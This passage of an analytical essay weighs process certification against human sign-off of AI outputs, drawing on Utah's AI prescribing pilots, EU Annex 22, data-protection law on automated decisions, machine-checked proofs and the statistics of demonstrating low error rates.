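Doctronic's service opened in January 2026 and charges patients $4 to renew a prescription. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla's service began in October and is the first of the three to issue new prescriptions. The table's figure for Doctronic's later sampling comes from the legal news site Mondaq.

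The stages resemble the heavy early sampling in process qualification. Legion's also have pass marks fixed in advance, as process qualification does. The Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Legion's system must also hand a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. How much anyone can infer about safety from these patient numbers is a separate statistical question.

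Doctronic's early results would not have met Legion's standard. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They would not have signed the other 9% without more information, such as laboratory results, though that doesn't mean they thought those renewals were wrong. They thought 31% of the cases passed to them had not needed a doctor.

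Later figures are harder to interpret. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, two doctors disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. Doctronic has announced 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The state is only now checking those figures, using ten volunteer clinicians.

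Agreement with a doctor is also weaker evidence if the doctor judges from what the AI has collected. Some of the medicines on Doctronic's list are safe only with regular blood tests. Researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic found nothing in public documents showing that the system receives patients' laboratory results, and pointed out that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." If it does not receive them, a doctor looking at the same screen would not see them either. The Newcastle hospital had a similar problem when it checked one inaccurate autoclave thermometer against another.

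#### Who approved the process

Utah has allowed these pipelines to operate but has not certified them. Its contract with Nolla, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), grants "regulatory mitigation only" and is expressly not an approval of the technology. FDA, by contrast, judges whether a company's sterilisation cycle works before letting the company drop the sterility test.

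The renewal pilot's oversight board had five members, all AI specialists and none of them doctors, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement with Doctronic only after it was in place. In April, 11 of that board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats, have since come off the list because of safety concerns. A certifier who had consulted doctors might have left them off from the start.

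Responsibility in Utah is only partly clearer than under ordinary sign-off. Doctronic's prescriptions carry the name of one of its physicians, and Drug Topics (2026) reports that this will continue once the AI decides alone. The pharmacist will then see a doctor's name on a decision no doctor made, which is worse than no name because it suggests a check that did not happen. Doctronic has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable, but its terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration of disputes.

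Nolla's contract is better on this point because it makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system, and bars it from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. An injured patient then has one obvious party to pursue, and that party can change the pipeline. This answers much of the worry that no one is responsible for an output that no one has signed.

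### Diagnosis without a clinician

FDA has allowed software to diagnose patients without a clinician's signature since 2018. That year it authorised IDx-DR to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office take the photographs, but nobody there has to interpret them because the software determines whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist.

In the trial behind that decision, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared its results with those of an independent reading centre that had more detailed images. The software correctly identified 87.2% of people who had more than mild disease and 90.7% of those who did not. Both figures exceeded the required minimums of 85% and 82.5%, which were set before the trial.

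The system therefore missed about one person in eight who needed a referral. A steriliser that performed so badly would never get approval, but a manufacturer could use a better steriliser instead. Many people with diabetes do not have the yearly eye examination that doctors recommend, so the alternative to IDx-DR is often no examination. This kind of certification bases the acceptable error rate on what patients would otherwise get, so the rate can be quite high when they would get nothing.

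The trial is also a better model for validation than checking whether the software agrees with a supervising doctor, because it compared the software with a reading centre that had more information. Ordinary staff took the photographs in ordinary clinics, so the trial tested the whole process and not only the algorithm.

The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a European CE mark in 2022 for ChestLink, software that writes final reports on chest X-rays it classes as normal and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Radiologists don't have to sign the reports on normal X-rays, which are the most repetitive part of the work and the part where a tired reader probably adds least. However, if the software wrongly classes an X-ray as normal, no radiologist will see it.

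### Why FDA's precertification pilot ended

FDA has also tried certifying companies. Under a pilot it launched in July 2017, the agency would assess how well a company developed and monitored medical software, then give its individual products a lighter review or none. The nine participating firms included Apple and Verily, a sister company of Google.

FDA tested the idea by comparing such appraisals with its ordinary reviews of the same products. It ended the pilot in September 2022. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) gives the reasons, many of them legal. The agency could not require companies to provide extra information, and it needed clearance from the White House budget office to collect the same information from ten or more companies. It could use only its route for new types of device, so few products were available. Any special requirements it set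 for one of them would also have applied to equivalent products from companies outside the pilot.

Even a better law would have left some problems unsolved. FDA had not settled its criteria before the first appraisals, so the results were too vague to base decisions on. Its reviewers found that a short summary of an appraisal raised more questions than it answered. They needed either a plain statement that the company had passed or the full details.

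FDA also concluded that appraising the company could not replace reviewing each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. A well-run company can still build a product that does not work. FDA could not yet say even which low-risk products could go without further review.

This counts against certifying AI developers, but not much against certifying pipelines. Drug regulators let a company skip the sterility test for one sterilization cycle with a particular product, container and load, based on data from that cycle. They never allow it because the company is generally competent. The AI equivalent would be to approve Nolla's acne service, with its drug list and its rules for referring patients, and to require a new approval if Nolla wanted to treat asthma.

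One finding from the pilot did favour process evidence. FDA learned more from continuing measurements of how a company's processes performed, such as defects, complaints and withdrawn software versions, than from reading the company's written procedures. Any certificate for an AI pipeline should probably depend on continuing measurements of this kind.

### The choice in EU product law

European law already accepts approval of a production process as a full alternative to checking the products. Under the 2014 Measuring Instruments Directive, the maker of a household water meter can have an independent assessor, called a notified body, examine the design. The maker then chooses how to show that the meters it sells match that design.

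One option is production quality assurance, in which the notified body approves the factory's quality system, audits it regularly and may visit unannounced, but does not have to test the meters. The other is product verification, in which the notified body tests every meter or a random sample from each lot. A meter sold under either option carries the same CE mark, and the manufacturer signs a declaration accepting responsibility for it.

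Verification isn't always the stricter choice. The directive's sampling rule accepts about 95% of lots with 1% faulty meters and rejects about 95% of lots with 7%. A lot with 3% faulty meters would pass roughly half the time. EU medical device law offers a similar choice for some devices, but its product verification requires testing every device.

The useful precedent for AI is that a maker can drop product checks and still be liable for every product. The fit is poorer in another respect, because both options compare the product with an approved design. An inspector can tell whether a water meter matches its design, but no approved design exists for a correct decision about one person's disability claim. Anyone assessing a pipeline that decides such claims would first have to settle how to recognise a wrong answer.

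### When the law treats a computer's decision as an official's

If nobody signs an output, the law still has to establish whose decision it was. Some statutes attribute it to an official. Australia's *Migration Act 1958* lets the immigration minister arrange for a computer program to make certain visa decisions, which the minister is then "taken to have" made (quoted in Migration Alliance, 2014). Australia's social security law has a similar rule.

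This gives the applicant somebody to appeal against, and the government cannot disown the result by blaming the software. But it does not mean that the minister or anyone else has looked at the case.

The Migration Act also lets the minister replace an automated decision with one more favourable to the applicant if the program was not working correctly when the applicant received notice of the decision. The minister has no duty to consider doing so. The rule also helps only when the program malfunctioned, and an automated process can go badly wrong even when its software works correctly.

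That seems to have happened to Mr D, a man described in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025). He had applied for protection in Australia and won an appeal at a tribunal, which sent his case back to the immigration department. A second division of the tribunal, which was dealing with his family's applications, then found that it had no jurisdiction over his case because the first division had already decided it. Staff recorded the finding but not the reason. In October 2023 the department's system processed the record as if he had never made a valid appeal, and automatically cancelled the visa that let him stay and work while he waited.

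His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision. Staff told him to apply for a new visa and then rejected two applications, the second because nobody had revoked the cancellation. When he complained, the department said it could not review a decision once it was made. His employer had suspended him, and the family had no income for more than two months until the department granted his third application.

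The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had acted unlawfully and unreasonably. The department agreed to apologise, review how it records tribunal decisions and find out why the correction had taken so long. A person signing each cancellation might have caught the mistake, but several people later had the correct document and did not act on it. Mr D lacked someone with both the authority to overturn the computer's decision and a duty to check it when he objected. An assessor certifying such a pipeline would therefore have to examine how staff enter the data and handle complaints, as well as the software.

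## The case for checking and approving each AI output

The drug regulators who let companies drop the sterility test have been much less willing to trust AI in the same factories. In July 2025 they published a draft rule, *Annex 22*, for public comment. According to the European Commission, EMA's working group of inspectors wrote it with PIC/S. *Annex 22* covers models that have learned from data and are used in "critical" applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In these applications, companies could use only models that are static, meaning they stop learning once in use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always produce identical outputs.

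The drafters conclude that large language models and other generative AI do not qualify, and exclude them by name. Companies could still use them for non-critical work, but qualified staff would be responsible for making sure the outputs suit their purpose.

So the regulators with the most experience of releasing products on process evidence want people to be accountable for the outputs of language models. This supports signing every output in other fields only to the extent that the regulators' reasons are good.

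### What an admitted model has to show

Suppose a company wants a camera and an image model to replace the people who inspect filled vials for damage. An expert in the process first describes the images the model will receive, including rare variations, and notes where the model might make mistakes. The company then divides these images into subgroups, for example by type of defect or by factory.

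Subgroups matter because an average can hide a serious weakness. If the test set contained 900 scratched vials and 100 with hairline cracks, a model that caught 99% of the scratches and 60% of the cracks would still catch 95% of all defects. Cracks can let in bacteria, and the draft lets the company set a separate pass mark for them.

The expert sets the pass marks before testing begins, and they must be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. The company would need to know what share of cracked vials its inspectors catch now. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, writes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human work they want to automate. ISPE (2025), the society of pharmaceutical engineers, told EMA that a direct comparison may be impossible where AI changes the process. The requirement is still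 a good one, because a company that doesn't know how well its staff do a job can't say how much safety their signatures add.

The test data must cover every subgroup, with enough examples of each for adequate statistical confidence. The company has to verify the correct answers, for instance by having several experts label the images independently. It must also keep the test data away from the people who train the model, and log who has had access. If the company is too small to do this, someone who may have seen the test data can work on training only alongside a colleague who has not.

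During testing, the system records which features of an image contributed to each decision, so reviewers can tell whether the model rejected a vial because of a crack or because of a reflection. It also records a confidence score. If the score is very low, the company should consider having the model return "undecided" instead of a guess, and a person could then inspect the vial.

Once the model is in use, the company keeps it under change control, along with the surrounding system and process. If anything changes, even the vials, the company must decide whether to test the model again. It also monitors whether the model still performs well and whether the images still resemble the ones it was tested on.

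A model that meets all these conditions could accept or reject vials without a person looking at each one. The regulators are proposing something close to process certification for this kind of AI.

### Less testing in exchange for more review

The draft also allows for less thorough testing of a model that only advises an operator. In that case, the company must describe the operator's responsibility as part of the model's intended use, and monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any other manual task. Staff may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the model was tested.

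Checking each output is a substitute for evidence about the model. ISPE objects that reviewing every output may discourage companies from using machine learning. It suggests automated monitoring could flag anomalies for experts to review.

Replacing tests with human review makes sense only if reviewers can see the errors that the tests would have found. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a case where they could not. A client had built an AI tool that rated the risk of deviations in its factories. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. When staff compared several months of ratings by site, they found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as low or medium risk, although some should have been high. That site packaged medicines, but the tool had learned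 from a sterile manufacturing site and gave low scores when words such as "sterile" were absent.

A test that broke results down by site would probably have exposed the problem before anyone relied on the tool. Reviewers who saw one rating at a time were unlikely to notice it. This is one anecdote from someone who advises companies on compliance, but the same thing could happen wherever an error shows up only as a pattern across many outputs. A welfare agency's reviewers might approve every refusal without noticing that the pipeline refuses nearly everyone with a particular illness.

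Drapeau would have companies test the reviewer and the model together, as a media fill tests operators and their clean room. Reviewers would qualify for one task with one version of one system. To pass, they might have to spot a fabricated reference, an unsupported claim about what caused a deviation, or an altered fact, all under realistic time pressure. Reviewers miss many planted errors in experiments, so this would be better than assuming that a trained person will notice. It would also take away much of the saving from testing the model less.

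American regulators already enforce companies' duty to review AI outputs. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

### The ban is under reconsideration

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments before it closed on 7 October 2025 (EMA, 2026). Paris reported that many respondents opposed a blanket ban. ISPE was one of them, and it asked regulators to allow generative and continuously learning models even in critical uses, if companies evaluate the models rigorously and justify them based on risk.

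ISPE also objected to sorting every use into critical or non-critical, because risk is a matter of degree and the drafters do not explain what a "direct" impact is. The objection seems fair. If a Qualified Person reads only a language model's summary of a deviation report, that summary may lead them to release the batch, even though the model does not make the decision.

The regulators have been open to persuasion. In an interview with O'Connell (2026), *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, said the drafters would decide whether to stop asking if a model is deterministic and look instead at its effect on patients and products, and at how companies can reduce the risks.

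EMA held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The questions for experts, listed in the announcement *Good manufacturing practice*, included several about guardrails, the controls around a model that prevent or catch bad outputs. EMA asked what evidence would show that guardrails are reliable, how much human oversight they would still need, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

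According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), people from industry associations were to lead the discussion of all six topics on the open day. They know how factories work, but the associations' members want to use the technology, so regulators have reason to seek an answer to that last question elsewhere as well. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second day.

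EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for giving the European Commission a final text of Annex 22. The annex was still a draft on 4 November, and no final version appears to have come out by early December.

### Why the same question gets different answers

The ban's survival may depend on how much weight regulators give to determinism. A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates a score for each possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

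In practice it often does not, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

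To save time, a server running a language model processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the model adds numbers. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The numerical differences are usually tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains. The rest of the text may then diverge, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it.

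According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the usual explanation for a model's varying answers to the same prompt is incomplete. The explanation is that processors work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but a server that received exactly the same group of requests again would typically produce exactly the same answers. Whether a model is deterministic therefore depends on what counts as its input. It can be deterministic for an engineer who controls the whole server and unpredictable for a customer who sends it one prompt.

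Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the server. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the number of requests. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that one language model then gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but that the basic version of this fix reduced the work the server could handle by about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding a deterministic mode to SGLang, a program for running language models. LLM-42 enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it, so the slowdown falls mainly on those.

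If a company ran a frozen language model this way, the model would meet both of the draft's general conditions, but the draft would still exclude it by name. A neural network that inspects vials on a busy shared server could fail the determinism condition if inspectors applied it literally, because it depends on the same kind of arithmetic as the language model. The condition therefore does not separate the models the drafters want to admit from those they want to exclude.

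### Repeatable and still wrong

Repeatability lets investigators rerun a disputed case and see what the model did. A company can also run the same inputs every week and treat any difference in the outputs as a sign that someone has changed the system.

But a repeatable system can be reliably wrong, like a thermometer that always reads 2 °C too high. Suppose one pipeline always gives the same output for the same input and is wrong on 200 of 10,000 cases. Another varies from run to run and has a 1% chance of error on every case, so it makes about 100 mistakes. The variable pipeline is the safer of the two. Its operator could also run each case three times and take the majority answer. If the runs erred independently, with probability p each, the chance of a wrong majority on a yes-or-no question would be

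3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p at 1%, this comes to about three mistakes in 10,000 cases. Real models often repeat the same mistake, so the improvement would be smaller. Running the deterministic pipeline three times would not help.

The determinism condition also covers only identical inputs, and two patients rarely have identical records. A deterministic model might recommend a drug for one patient but not for another because a clerk wrote the date differently. Only tests on varied, realistic cases would reveal this.

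Drapeau points out that manufacturers have long validated processes that vary, including tests of a medicine's potency on living cells. They need to know how much a process varies and keep it within bounds. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that language models shouldn't be made deterministic at all, because variability is central to how they work. Determinism is the wrong test for a drug company to use even if the company rejects that argument.

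Drapeau has better reasons for caution. They would apply equally to a language model that never varied:

- A company that buys a model trained on much of the web may be unable to prove that its test cases were absent from the training data.
- When someone asks a language model to explain an answer, the explanation is simply more output, and may not describe how the model reached the answer.
- The probability that a model assigns to its words is not the probability that they are true, so a model can be wrong without triggering the "undecided" option.

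A company can do something about two of these. The draft itself suggests collecting test data after training has finished, so a company with a frozen model could test it on deviations that happened later. It could also measure whether the model's stated confidence deserves trust. ISPE suggests the Brier score, which for N predictions is

(1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability that answer i is right, and oᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that always claims 90% confidence and is right nine times in ten scores 0.09. If it is right only six times in ten, it scores 0.33, and the company knows not to rely on its confidence.

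The missing explanation is harder to make up for. It may not matter much when an AI inspects vials, because a laboratory can establish whether a vial is cracked, but it matters more when the output is a decision about a person.

### What an applicant is owed

Someone who is refused a disability benefit may want to know why and to have somebody look at what is unusual about their case. Telling them the system is right 99% of the time does not explain the refusal or give their case that attention. The figure measures the agency's performance over thousands of claims, and it would be just as true if this refusal were one of the mistakes.

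One argument for checking each output is that whoever decides something important about a person should be answerable for it, which means being able to give reasons and respond to objections. On this view, an accurate pipeline with no person answerable for its decisions still wrongs the people it rejects, even those it rejects correctly, because they have no one to reason with.

A patient doesn't need to know why a company released a particular tablet, as long as it is good, because the tablets in a batch are interchangeable. But a decision on a benefit claim depends on facts about the claimant, who often knows things that the agency does not. A claimant told that the agency thinks they can lift 10 kg can send in a medical report showing that they can't, and would not know what to send without that reason.

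But a signature doesn't guarantee any of this. An official who approves 300 refusals a day has not seriously considered most of them, and may know no more about the reasons than the applicant does. The argument supports having someone who can understand the decision and change it. Legal systems differ on the separate question of whether that person must act before every decision or only when somebody objects.

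#### The right to a human in EU data law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented, or when EU or national law authorises it. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

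A company cannot escape these rules by adding a person who simply accepts the computer's decision. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, which concerned a German agency that calculates credit scores for banks, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. European data protection authorities similarly say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result.

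The court ruled on explanations of automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their personal data to reach the result, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. A language model's own account of its answer could be easy to understand and still fail to meet this standard if it does not describe how the model actually reached that answer.

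#### Where German law draws the line

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. Under this section, software may calculate a fee from a fixed table but may not decide whether hardship justifies waiving it.

The boundary follows from the idea of answerability. An official with discretion must weigh the circumstances of the case, which a program that applies fixed conditions does not do. When German authorities do automate a decision, the same Act requires them to consider relevant facts that a person has raised and the automatic procedure would miss. But it lets them leave out the reasons for an automated decision if the circumstances don't call for them.

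Language models make this line harder to defend and more important. Unlike older software, they can write a plausible discussion of hardship, so an agency may be tempted to use them for the very decisions that section 35a reserves for people, even though such a discussion is not evidence that anyone weighed the circumstances.

#### A letter without a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court had to rule on whether a decision requires human thought. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. He received a letter in a Deputy Commissioner's name stating that the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid it, but the tax office later said that the letter had been a mistake and that he still owed interest. An official had typed details into a computer system, which generated the letter from a template, and had not checked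 the wording before it went out.

Two of the three judges found for the tax office. They held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward expression of it, and nobody at the tax office had concluded that Mr Pintarich should be let off the interest. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He argued that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with technology, because agencies increasingly make decisions without human thought. He also argued that people should be able to rely on what an agency tells them.

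The Pintarich case is awkward for anyone who wants a person behind every output. The majority held that a decision requires human thought, so Mr Pintarich could not hold the tax office to its own letter. An agency that leaves people out of its process should at least be bound by the results. Statutes that treat a computer's decision as an official's avoid the outcome in Pintarich.

### Decisions that nobody reads

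A strong reply to the answerability argument is that governments already decide millions of cases by rules and samples. German tax offices can issue income tax assessments fully automatically unless something calls for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers can use a free-text field on the return to ask an official to look at something. The tax code also requires officials to examine the returns that the software flags and a sufficient number chosen at random. These examinations are similar to the continuing checks on a validated drug process.

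Even decisions that appear individual often depend on general rules. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the US Supreme Court allowed the government to use a table to determine whether suitable jobs exist for a disabled person. Officials assess each person's physical ability, age, education and experience before applying the table, but they don't have to establish again at every hearing what jobs the economy offers.

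In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) doubts that people have a general right to a human decision, and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may serve them better. Human officials are also biased and inconsistent, and often cannot explain their own judgements accurately.

This reply is strong against the claim that someone must consider every case in advance. Few taxpayers feel wronged when their assessment is correct but no official has read it. The reply is much weaker against the claim that people should be able to get reasons and a fresh look on request, since the German system provides a way to reach an official and the American claimant still gets a hearing. Mr D, whose Australian visa a computer cancelled by mistake, needed that kind of recourse and could not get it for more than two months.

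The precedents also involve decisions with clear rules. Tax software applies conditions that a legislature wrote, and anyone can check its result against them. A language model that judges how badly pain limits someone's life has no such rule to follow. An agency that cannot cite a rule has to give some other reason for its decision, and at present a person is better placed than a model to give that reason and defend it.

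An agency could concentrate its staff on the claims it might refuse. Suppose it receives 100,000 claims a year and has enough staff to spend four minutes on each. If the pipeline approved 80,000 claims automatically and passed the other 20,000 to officials, they could spend 20 minutes on each. A person would then have considered every claim the agency refused. The agency would still have to check a sample of the approvals, because people who benefit from a mistaken approval are unlikely to report it.

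The same arrangement would be dangerous in prescribing. The worst errors there are often approvals, such as renewing a drug that the patient's kidneys can no longer cope with. A right to object doesn't protect patients who don't know that anything is wrong, and in these cases they may not. The case for having a doctor approve prescriptions beforehand therefore has to rest mainly on how many errors the doctor would catch.

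### Proofs that need no signature

A computer can check some AI outputs, so nobody has to choose between trusting the process and trusting a reviewer. Understanding AI (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, on 20 November 2026. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

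No person could have approved the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis by reading it, because that would take about 24 years of full-time work at ten seconds a line. But the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, used further computer checks to confirm both the proof and a shorter version of 76,000 lines.

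Claude's error rate doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. A sound proof checker rejects effectively every faulty proof, so almost nothing wrong gets through even if Claude is wrong 99% of the time. Failed attempts only waste computing time. It also doesn't matter whether Claude would produce the same proof twice.

A proof check also has none of the sterility test's weaknesses. It covers the whole output instead of a sample and leaves the output intact, and anyone with a suitable computer can repeat it. People still have to trust the checking program, but it is far smaller than the AI, and different groups can write their own versions and compare the results.

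They also have to check that the proof is of the right statement. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but not that the statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. The statement is only a few lines long in Lean's main library, so experts can read it and the definitions behind it carefully.

Other outputs can be checked in the same way when someone can state exactly what a correct one looks like. A program can confirm that a staff timetable gives every nurse the required rest, or that two numbers multiply to give a third, without knowing how the AI found the answer. For a prescription, it can check every dose against the permitted range and every drug against a list of known interactions. It cannot confirm that the drug is the right treatment, because nobody has fully specified what makes a treatment right for a patient, and the patient's record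 may lack some of the facts such a specification would need.

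## How low an error rate validation could demonstrate

Most AI outputs can't be checked exactly, as a mathematical proof can, so an assessor would have to test the pipeline on sample cases and estimate its error rate. Supporters of process certification and supporters of individual sign-off first disagree about how low an error rate such a test could establish. Someone who wants a doctor to sign each prescription can reasonably ask for evidence that the pipeline is safe without that signature, and a few hundred correct answers are weaker evidence than they seem.

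### What a clean trial establishes

Suppose a pipeline is wrong in a fraction p of cases. The chance that it gets n independent cases right in a row is (1 − p)^n, the same formula that gives the chance of missing a contaminated bottle. To find the highest error rate that a clean trial leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

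The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for more than about 30 cases the answer is roughly 3/n.

| Cases tested | Highest plausible error rate with no errors | With one error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.0016% |
| 3 million | One in a million | 1.6 in a million |

The first two rows match the two stages of doctors' review in Nolla's Utah pilot. Even if the doctors found no errors in the 500, the true error rate could be as high as one in 170.

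AI developers use the same arithmetic. OpenAI notes that a sample of 100,000 conversations gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour whose true rate is about 0.003%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that near-perfect scores on existing benchmarks can hide the difference between a model that is right 99.9% of the time and one that is right 99.999%. By the table, a test with no errors would need 3,000 cases to support a claim of 99.9% and 300,000 to support 99.999%.

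A computer could run three million cases, but somebody has to decide whether each answer is right. At five minutes a case, checking them would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 140 people.

### Why real trials establish less

The formula assumes that the test cases are independent and represent the people the pipeline will serve, and that the assessor recognises every wrong answer. Real trials do not fully meet any of these assumptions.

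A trial of 3,000 patients with no errors supports an overall error rate below 0.1%. But if 1% of the patients have severe kidney disease, the trial includes only 30 of them, and their error rate could be as high as 9.5%. To show a rate below 0.1% separately for 20 groups, the developer would need 3,000 patients from each, or 60,000 in all. Even then, if the true rate in every group were exactly 0.1%, there would be a 64% chance that at least one group would show no errors by luck. Keeping that chance to 5% takes about 6,000 patients per group, or 120,000 in all.

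Mistakes in the answer key can hide errors. If reviewers notice only a fraction d of the wrong answers, the upper limit on the error rate rises from about 3/n to about 3/(nd), where n is the number of cases. If they catch 45%, roughly the share that the most experienced radiologists caught, 500 cases with no errors found support a limit of 1.3% instead of 0.6%.

The answer key can also be wrong when the pipeline is right. If the key had one mistake per 1,000 cases, a perfect pipeline would appear to make about 3,000 errors in three million cases. Experts could re-examine each disagreement, but this would not catch cases where the key and the pipeline had made the same mistake.

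Errors also cluster. A pipeline might misread the medication lists from one clinic's record system and work perfectly everywhere else. Statisticians allow for this by estimating how many independent cases a clustered sample is worth:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of cases from each clinic, and ρ measures how strongly errors within a clinic are correlated, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they all occur together. With 20 cases from each of 25 clinics and a ρ of 0.2, the 500 cases provide as much information as about 104 independent cases, and the limit rises from 0.6% to nearly 3%. With a ρ of 1, extra cases from the same clinic add no information, so the trial tests only 25 clinics, and up to 11% of clinics could have the fault.

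### The classic case against relying on tests

Aviation engineers met this problem decades ago, when manufacturers began using software for flight controls. A common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a test of a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

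Testing can still take impractically long when engineers fix faults as they appear and project the improvement forward. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if this trend had continued perfectly, programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

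Littlewood and Strigini (1993) conclude in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing. By the same reasoning, a pipeline that has handled 500 cases without error has about an even chance of getting the next 500 all right. Repairs may not improve those odds, because a fix can introduce a new fault of any severity. A developer who changes a pipeline after an error therefore cannot simply combine the clean cases from before and after the change.

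Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence about how a company develops its software, which bears directly on process certification. If a development method has produced n sufficiently reliable products in n attempts, and the observer again starts without prior knowledge, the chance that the next product will be reliable enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the next product still has a one-in-12 chance of falling short. A good record justifies some confidence in a developer, but nowhere near enough to support a one-in-a-million claim about its latest product.

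Very reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, but they argue that nobody could have demonstrated such reliability by testing before the switches went into use.

#### Faster tests and other replies

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. If a system receives few inputs in use but can process each one quickly, a short test can cover many years of use. For a system that received one input a day and took a tenth of a second to test on each, testing would take about 16 months instead of a million years. AI pipelines that write prescriptions or decide claims come closer to this exception than flight controls do, because an operator can run thousands of past cases at once.

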